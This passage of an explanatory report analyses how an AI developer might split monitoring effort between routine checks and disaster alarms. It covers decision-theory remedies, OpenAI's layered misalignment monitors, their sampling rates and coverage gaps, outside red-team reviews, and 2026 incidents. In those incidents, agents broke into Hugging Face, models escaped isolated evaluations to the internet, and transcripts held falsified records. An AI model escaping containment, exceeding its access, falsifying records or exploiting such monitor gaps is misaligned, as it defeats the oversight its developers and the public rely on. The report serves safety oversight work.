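The table shows the regret from each guess, which is the value lost compared with the best split for the true probability. The last row shows the split that minimizes the largest regret.

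| Expected loss the company assumes | Units on routine checks | Regret if the truth is $0.1 million ($ thousand a year) | Regret if the truth is $1 million | Regret if the truth is $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5 | 713 | 480 | 0 |
| $1 million | 43 | 70 | 0 | 1,151 |
| $0.1 million | 82 | 0 | 169 | 3,712 |
| None (smallest maximum regret) | 22 | 276 | 107 | 276 |

Understating the probability of disaster a hundredfold costs about $3.7 million a year, while overstating it a hundredfold costs about $0.7 million. In dollar terms, it therefore seems better to spend too much on the alarm than too little. But overstating loses 71% of the benefit the company could have gained by averting losses, compared with 58% for understating, so it is the worse mistake by that measure.

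A company that can put probabilities on its guesses can use the average of V instead of looking at regret, because the loss averted is proportional to V. If V is equally likely to be $10 million or $0.1 million, the average is about $5 million and routine checks should get 16.5 units. Doubt about the estimate changes the split only if it changes the average.

### The optimizer's curse

Some estimation errors are predictable. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. An option often ranks first partly because its value was overestimated. For the same reason, the hazard that looks largest on a list is probably smaller than it looks.

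The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. That second estimate is right on average, and the truly best option is worth at least as much as the winner. So the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and higher whenever errors affect the choice.

In the original examples, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), if three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54. This overestimate, called the optimizer's curse, shrinks when the options really differ, but less than the original paper claimed. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average error of 0.54 standard deviations, instead of the 0.22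 originally printed, for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. In that case, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time.

Suppose a company lists ten possible disasters, each with a true expected loss of $1 million a year, and its estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The largest of the ten estimates will typically be about $5.4 million. If the typical error is a factor of ten, the largest estimate will typically be about $35 million.

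Hazards with little data are especially likely to reach the top of the list because their estimates are more likely to be far too high. An estimate with a typical error of a factor of ten has a 16% chance of being more than ten times too high. If the typical error is a factor of two, the chance is about 0.045%.

Some errors affect all the disaster estimates, such as a wrong assumption about how capable next year's models will be. These shared errors reduce the optimizer's curse because they don't favour one disaster over another. But they still distort the comparison between disasters and routine failures, because the company can count routine failures instead of estimating them.

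### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the company would have believed without it, which pulls extreme estimates toward more ordinary values. They call this "disciplined skepticism", though statisticians know it as shrinkage.

Suppose the company knows of many comparable hazards. Their middle expected loss is $100,000 a year, and they typically differ from it by a factor of ten in either direction. The company's own estimate for the disaster is $10 million, which is two powers of ten higher. If the hazards have a standard deviation of τ powers of ten and the estimate has an error of σ powers of ten, the estimate should get a weight of

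τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here τ is 1. If σ is also 1, the weight is a half, and the company should move halfway back, to $1 million. The true value is as likely to be above $1 million as below it, but the company should base its split on the average, which is about $3.8 million. The average is higher because a value ten times higher raises it much more than a value ten times lower reduces it.

| Typical error in the company's estimate | Weight on the estimate | Middle value after shrinkage | Average after shrinkage | Units on routine checks |
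|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 80% | $4.0 million | $6.8 million | 12 |
| Factor of 10 | 50% | $1.0 million | $3.8 million | 21 |
| Factor of 100 | 20% | $0.25 million | $2.1 million | 31 |

Even a company with no information about this particular disaster would use the average for comparable hazards, about $1.4 million, and spend 62 units on the alarm. Having little data is a reason to distrust a high estimate, but not to treat the disaster as negligible.

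Shrinkage works well where people can check it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that one form of it reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in real experiments at Meta. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several corrections for online experiments and found that none was best for every purpose. Uncorrected estimates work well for choosing the best option, because only the ranking matters. A team dividing a budget also needs to know how large each hazard is, so it needs corrected estimates.

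Comparable hazards are hard to find. An online retailer can learn from thousands of past experiments, but there is no similar record of AI disasters. Ben-Haim raises this objection to Smith and Winkler's method, asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. If the company chose a middle value of $1 million for comparable hazards instead of $100,000, the second row of the table would give an average of about $12 million and only 2 units for routine checks.

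### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The average also depends heavily on how large the losses could be. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that some catastrophes may have no finite figure to use. His "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), concerns a society that has to learn from past observations how widely its future consumption could vary.

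If outcomes followed a bell curve with a known spread, extreme outcomes would be too improbable to matter much. But people who estimate the spread from a limited number of observations must allow for the chance that it is much larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a distribution with a heavy tail. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it, because people rarely observe extreme events.

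In Weitzman's model, the probability of a catastrophe falls as a power of its severity, while the harm grows exponentially. As a simplified example, suppose the probability of severity s is proportional to 1/s¹⁰ and the harm doubles with each step in severity. Probability times harm is then about 0.0000001 at severity 10, 0.01 at severity 50 and over 10 billion at severity 100. The sum over all severities has no limit. In the theorem, the amount people should give up today to secure one more unit of future consumption becomes infinite.

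Weitzman didn't think society should spend an infinite amount, so he set a floor below which consumption can't fall and tied it to the value people place on the survival of civilisation. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. The amount is then finite, but it depends on a number nobody knows. He concluded that, other things being equal, vaguer estimates of catastrophic risk deserve more attention. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular way of formalising them.

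The theorem doesn't apply to a hazard that can damage only a limited part of what people have, so the theorem matters more to a regulator than to a company that counts only its own losses.

### Nordhaus's reply

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepts that Weitzman made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), sets out two of them: the probability distribution must have a heavy enough tail, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic, because societies do tolerate tiny risks of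 ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

To test the first condition, he collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Disasters in general had a Pareto exponent of about 4.2, and the most extreme had one of about 2.4. Whether such a tail is heavy enough to produce an infinite result depends on how strongly people dislike being poor, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 2, which Weitzman used, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. Nordhaus calculated that an exponent of 3 would produce an infinite result only if the coefficient were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

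His calculation seems to mix two definitions of the exponent, and with the one he used for the data, the threshold should be 3 instead of 4. Weitzman's coefficient of 2 is still below the exponent for the most extreme disasters, but not by much given that exponent's standard error of 0.75. Nordhaus's evidence gives good reason to doubt that the theorem applies to economic collapses like those since 1950, but it can't rule out a new kind of disaster with a heavier tail.

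A large expected loss doesn't by itself justify spending, even if the loss is infinite. In Nordhaus's example, if an asteroid strike would be infinitely bad but no policy could prevent the worst cases, those cases shouldn't affect policy.

Nordhaus also suggests repeating the calculation with rarer and rarer events included to see whether the best policy stops changing. Suppose the invented company has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a disaster costing at least $100 million. The next table shows the best spending on routine checks for two possible tails of the loss distribution. The company counts any loss above the limit as equal to the limit.

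| Largest loss counted | Units on routine checks if disasters ten times as costly are 10 times as rare | Units if they are 100 times as rare |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 24 | 33 |
| $10 billion | 15 | 32 |
| $100 billion | 9 | 32 |
| $1 trillion | 5 | 32 |
| $100 trillion | 0 | 32 |

With the thinner tail, the answer hardly changes after the first row, but with the heavier one, each tenfold increase in the limit adds another $2.3 million to the yearly expected loss, until routine checks get nothing. For a company in the middle column, the choice of limit therefore determines how the budget is divided.

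### Pascal's mugging

A related problem arises even without infinite losses. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* traces it to a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In Bostrom's (2009) version, also titled *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But the stranger can make the promise as large as he likes, and Pascal has committed himself to maximising expected value, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

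In the monitoring version, an analyst warns the invented company of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. With the original detection curves, the company should spend its whole budget on the alarm if the yearly chance of this disaster is above about 1 in 74,000. Routine checks therefore get nothing if the chance is 1 in 50,000, but 70 units if it is 1 in 5 million. Nobody at the company could tell those two probabilities apart, and if someone refuted the higher one, the analyst could suggest a disaster ten times as large.

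Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replies that Pascal's confidence should fall as the promised sum rises. Bostrom's Pascal already reasons this way about money. He gives the stranger perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of repaying ten times the wallet's contents, and a much lower chance of repaying 20,000 livres. If the probability falls at least tenfold whenever the promise grows tenfold, a bigger promise doesn't make the offer any better. If it falls more slowly, the stranger can still persuade Pascal by promising enough.

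The economist Robin Hanson proposed a rule of this kind, a "leverage penalty" on claims that one person can affect a vast number of others. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make people dismiss such claims even when they are probable enough to deserve attention. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) considers a reply closer to the optimizer's curse, in which a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected value calculations.

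There are good arguments for taking small probabilities seriously. The EA Forum article compares work on improbable catastrophes with voting, which people don't usually regard as a mugging even though one vote is very unlikely to decide an election. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner acting for all of humanity, who would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction from AI. A rule that ignored every probability below one in a million would also let a company split a large risk into many small ones and ignore them all.

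But a large loss multiplied by an invented probability shouldn't decide the budget. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows how easily it could. The paper replaces the magical stranger in the original Pascal's mugging thought experiment with plausible claims about humanity's long-term future and everyday actions that have a minute chance of affecting it. Many such claims would compete for the same money, and the calculation would favour the one with the largest claimed loss.

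A team can distinguish an ordinary small risk from a Pascal's mugging by asking whether the probability rests on evidence independent of the size of the loss. For example, astronomers can count asteroids without deciding how bad an impact would be. The team should also ask how much its spending would reduce the risk. If nobody can even roughly estimate how much 80 units would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the size of the loss doesn't justify spending them.

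### What each remedy does to the budget

Each remedy in the table below changes the original split of 5 units for routine checks and 95 for the alarm.

| Remedy | What the company has to assume | Routine checks | Alarm | Unlisted hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the estimate | It knows roughly how large comparable hazards are (here, its estimate has a typical error of a factor of ten) | 21 | 79 | 0 |
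| Capping the loss | No loss above the cap matters to it (here, $200 million) | 32 | 68 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | The expected loss is between $0.1 million and $10 million | 22 | 78 | 0 |
| Reserving a fixed share | Its list of hazards is incomplete (here, it reserves 10 units) | 3 | 87 | 10 |

The cap could represent a company worth $200 million, with the other $800 million of the disaster's cost falling on others. If the public's losses count as well, the capped split prevents about $620,000 less in losses a year than the original split. A regulator therefore shouldn't accept a cap based on the company's own worth.

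Minimax regret, which means minimising the largest regret, gives the company the same split as if it believed the expected loss was $3.6 million, even though the method seems to avoid probabilities. The result depends entirely on the ends of the range. If the company raises the upper end from $10 million to $100 million, routine checks fall from 22 units to 2.5. Someone who wanted more money for the alarm could get it by naming a more extreme worst case, as in Pascal's mugging.

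Reserving money guards against a different mistake, leaving a hazard off the list. If the original estimate was right and no hazards are missing, a 10-unit reserve costs the company about $404,000 a year. If open-ended searching is as productive as the alarm, ten units give a 9.5% chance of detecting an unlisted disaster. The reserve then pays for itself only if unlisted disasters have an expected loss of at least $4.2 million a year. Nobody can estimate that figure directly, though a team could check how many of its past serious incidents involved unlisted hazards.

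Shrinkage is the best of these methods when the company has any relevant record, because new evidence can correct the result. Minimax regret is a reasonable fallback if people agree on the range before they see how it affects their budgets. The company can also reserve a share of the budget with either method.

### Learning from an alarm that never sounds

A disaster alarm may go years without a true case, so the company can correct its estimate only very slowly from the alarm's record. Suppose the company thinks the yearly chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. After ten years without a disaster, the higher figure is still 47.5% likely, and the best spending on routine checks has risen only from 16.5 units to 17.3. The probability of the higher figure would fall to 10% only after about 221 years without a disaster.

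The calculation assumes that a disaster would be obvious. If one could go unnoticed, for example because a model secretly sabotages research, and the alarm catches only one case in five, the wait grows to about 1,100 years. Drills and planted cases don't shorten the wait, because they don't show how often real disasters happen.

Companies could learn faster by sharing records. Twenty companies with similar, independent risks would collect 221 years of experience in about 11 years. However, companies that rely on the same model could all have the same flaw, and their combined records would provide much less evidence than records from twenty independent companies.

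How a team combines estimates also matters. Nordhaus criticises Weitzman for averaging the pessimistic ends of 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose one study uses 10 observations and another 10,000, all drawn from the same bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The 95th percentile for the estimated average is about 0.52 in the small study and 0.016 in the large one. Averaging these gives 0.27, but pooling the data gives 0.016. A team that averages its experts' worst cases could overstate the risk in the same way, unless the experts all rely on the same information.

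Nordhaus also shows how to use evidence that is biased in a known direction. Antarctic ice cores record 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, a simple comparison overstates the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature. He therefore treats the resulting figure, about 11 °C for each doubling, as an upper bound. In the earlier example of leaked passwords, if a leak requires a permission violation, the frequency of violations is likewise an upper bound on the frequency of leaks.

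Better estimates are worth paying for. If the company believes that $10 million and $0.1 million are equally likely, learning the true figure would be worth about $256,000 a year on average. The company could spend up to 12 of its 100 units each year to learn it and be no worse off. Real research would be worth less because it would only narrow the range. Still, a company with no evidence for its disaster estimate should probably spend a few units on getting some.

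## How do AI developers divide their monitoring effort in practice?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing severe risks, but none appears to publish how it divides its monitoring budget. Their documents, and the findings of outsiders they have given access to, still give some idea of what they check constantly and what prompts them to check more closely.

### The published frameworks

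OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to separating routine checks from deeper work. When updating it in April 2025, OpenAI described a growing set of automated "scalable evaluations" that can keep pace with frequent model updates, alongside expert-led "deep dives". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the automated tests as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent.

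At OpenAI, deeper work can start when the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, asks for further evaluation before a release. It can also start when a model reaches a capability level called Critical, at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards even during development. OpenAI first put a model at this level in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

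OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* then argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). By November, a model needed one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Some in-depth safety work now happens at fixed points, whether or not a routine test has found anything.

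Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI decide for themselves how often outside evaluations are worth paying for. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which both provide for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate". OpenAI promises them when they are "available and feasible". Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, and METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report in October and November. The law is starting to set a minimum, and Illinois requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year.

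Charnock and colleagues describe a routine check in which AI models score Anthropic's training environments for signs that they would reward power-seeking, and people read only the highest-scoring ones. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not measured how well its screening of environments works, and that it did not catch some problems until after training had begun. Google describes software that compares each action an agent proposes with fixed rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user.

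### Four layers at OpenAI

OpenAI has disclosed more about its daily monitoring than any other developer. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of monitoring (summarised in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*). Each layer handles fewer cases than the one before and costs more per case.

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms.
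2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence.
4. On sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI sends activity from frontier reinforcement learning and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, straight to the language model, bypassing the classifiers. For other work, it sends the language model whatever the classifiers flag and a random 5% of the rest. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI includes the random sample because it is still finding out whether the classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

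The random sample is a sensible precaution, but it works much better for repeated faults than for disasters. If the classifiers always miss a certain behaviour, a single occurrence has a 5% chance of reaching the next layer. There must be 59 separate occurrences before the chance that at least one gets there reaches 95%.

OpenAI has given one cost figure for its monitoring. In August, Constantin reported that new classifiers, meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, added roughly 20% to computing costs. That figure leaves out staff, and it may no longer describe the system. OpenAI required the classifiers for reinforcement learning on its stronger models at the time, but by October it was running frontier training without them. Because the same layers of monitoring look for both ordinary rule-breaking and signs of a disaster, OpenAI itself might find it hard to say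 how much it spends on each.

### How much the monitors cover

In an earlier account of its internal coding agents, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the later three-week exercise by outsiders, mentioned above, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. One of its main aims was to estimate how much agent activity the company monitored.

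CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that an estimated 75% to 94% of activity by agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring, and 99.2% for internal Codex agents. But Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports that a fault left about 10% of the eligible Codex traffic unmonitored from May to July. OpenAI's staff had spotted the fault before METR's visit and fixed it during the exercise. Together, these figures imply that the monitor saw about 89% of Codex traffic in those months, though the two accounts cover different periods and may define traffic differently.

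The share of traffic a developer monitors is also a poor guide to the share of risk it covers. The Hugging Face break-in began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's monitors were not running. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that monitors 99% of its traffic but leaves out its most dangerous experiments could be missing most of the expected loss.

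Suppose the alarm doesn't cover the activity behind a quarter of the invented company's disaster risk. The best split would then be about 10 units for routine checks and 90 for the alarm, and it would avert about $4.8 million a year instead of $6.35 million. The company could spend up to a third of its budget on closing this gap without ending up worse off.

OpenAI says it has since widened its coverage and now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and most work by other models that it rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking (The Tribune, *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*).

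### From a flag to a reviewer

Anthropic has published more about how well its monitors detect misbehaviour than about what happens after they detect it. Charnock and colleagues cite its reported catch rates above 80%. In a separate test, the monitors Anthropic uses during training reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, which are ways for a model to score well without doing the task properly. In a harsher test, where the model could keep revising its hacks, about 40% of the hacks fell below the severity threshold, though Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard.

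Anthropic admits, however, that it has not extensively evaluated the stages of its monitoring in which software summarises flagged activity and people review it. It also occasionally changes its filters without checking how this affects sensitivity. If the monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and reviewers recognise 90% of those, the whole system catches 72%. If poor summaries mean reviewers recognise only half, it catches 40%. Anthropic's published catch rate is compatible with either figure. Planted cases, described earlier, would be a fairly cheap way to measure how much the whole system catches.

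METR found that letting monitors read an agent's written reasoning raised their average catch rate from 52% to 80%. The 80% rate could fall as models change. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute report that Astra is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6, at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes. A developer that relies on reading models' reasoning might therefore have to spend more in future to detect the same share of harm.

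### Outside evaluators at work

One METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 and found that some kinds of internal agent activity were not monitored at all. A test from outside would probably have missed such problems. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. According to METR (2026), none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, and Anthropic has patched some of them.

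The exercise covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. The published account doesn't mention any test of how Anthropic escalates and reviews flags, a process that Anthropic itself has not extensively evaluated.

The six-day investigation at OpenAI instead aimed to reconstruct what the agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor carried it out, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. At five seconds per entry, one person would need almost 1,700 hours to read the message board alone, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

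The investigators also could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained falsified records. An investigation that starts after the event depends on whatever records exist, so spending on complete, tamper-proof logs may help the next investigation more than spending on extra investigators.

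The longer exercise on OpenAI's monitoring also had limits. It covered the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already replacing parts of it. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. The public got a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

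Charnock and colleagues recommend that such assessments become continuous, because monitoring systems change so often that findings soon go out of date. The OpenAI exercise supports this, since its summary appeared three months after the date of the system it describes. They want assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). They also want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and be able to take unresolved serious concerns to the company's board or another oversight body. Until continuous assessment is possible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits, plus a new one after any serious incident.

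They expect the benefits to substantially outweigh the costs, but they base this on judgement rather than calculation. Continuously assessing several developers would occupy many of the few available experts. An arrangement that needs fewer experts might keep one or two evaluators on site to track changes and bring in a larger team only when something important has changed.

So far OpenAI has agreed to less than Charnock and colleagues recommend. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside groups. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. A broader METR assessment of the monitors is still under negotiation. The blogger thezvi,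 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but objects that they will have much less access than employees, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. For a regulator, the second objection is more serious, because a monitoring plan can prevent losses only if the company carries it out.

### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

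The table gives the known timing of six incidents. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers the September incident.

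| Incident | Date of event | Date of discovery | Date of disclosure | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (the break-in); 20 July (OpenAI's role) | 16 July, by Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations from misconfigured evaluations | From April | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown |
| Meta model compromises another company's systems from a misconfigured evaluation | Unknown | Unknown | August | Unknown |
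| OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | 20 September | 20 September, within 15 minutes | By 25 September | OpenAI's monitors |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. When it later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running, the monitors raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This suggests that wider routine coverage would have helped considerably.

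But the replay can't separate the effect of wider coverage from that of a better alarm, because OpenAI had both extended and improved its monitors. OpenAI had also studied the incident before it ran the test, and Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent check of the result. It is unknown whether the July monitors would have caught the agents if OpenAI had switched them on. A faster response could have saved at most the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery of its own role. The attack was already over by then, so those days mattered only for the clean-up.

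Anthropic's incidents are stronger evidence for cheap routine checks. Its evaluation machines had live internet access when the models on them were supposed to be isolated. A weekly test of whether the machines could reach the internet would have found a lasting fault of this kind after three or four days on average. The breaches went back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July. The date of discovery is missing, so the actual lag could have been as long as four months or much shorter. The same test might have helped Meta, which had a similar misconfiguration, but the dates of that event and its discovery are also missing.

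In September OpenAI's monitoring worked. The Tribune reports that a person began reviewing the case three minutes after the monitors flagged it, for a total lag of about 18 minutes. An instant human response could have saved only three of those minutes, so any large improvement would have to come from a quicker alarm or from isolation strong enough to keep the model off the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a control that can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The incident still set OpenAI's work back considerably, because the company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days in response.

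Without dates for the Medicare or Gemini incidents, we cannot tell whether coverage, detection or response was the weak point in either.

The table also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. It omits violations that nobody has noticed yet, so typical detection lags are probably longer than those listed.
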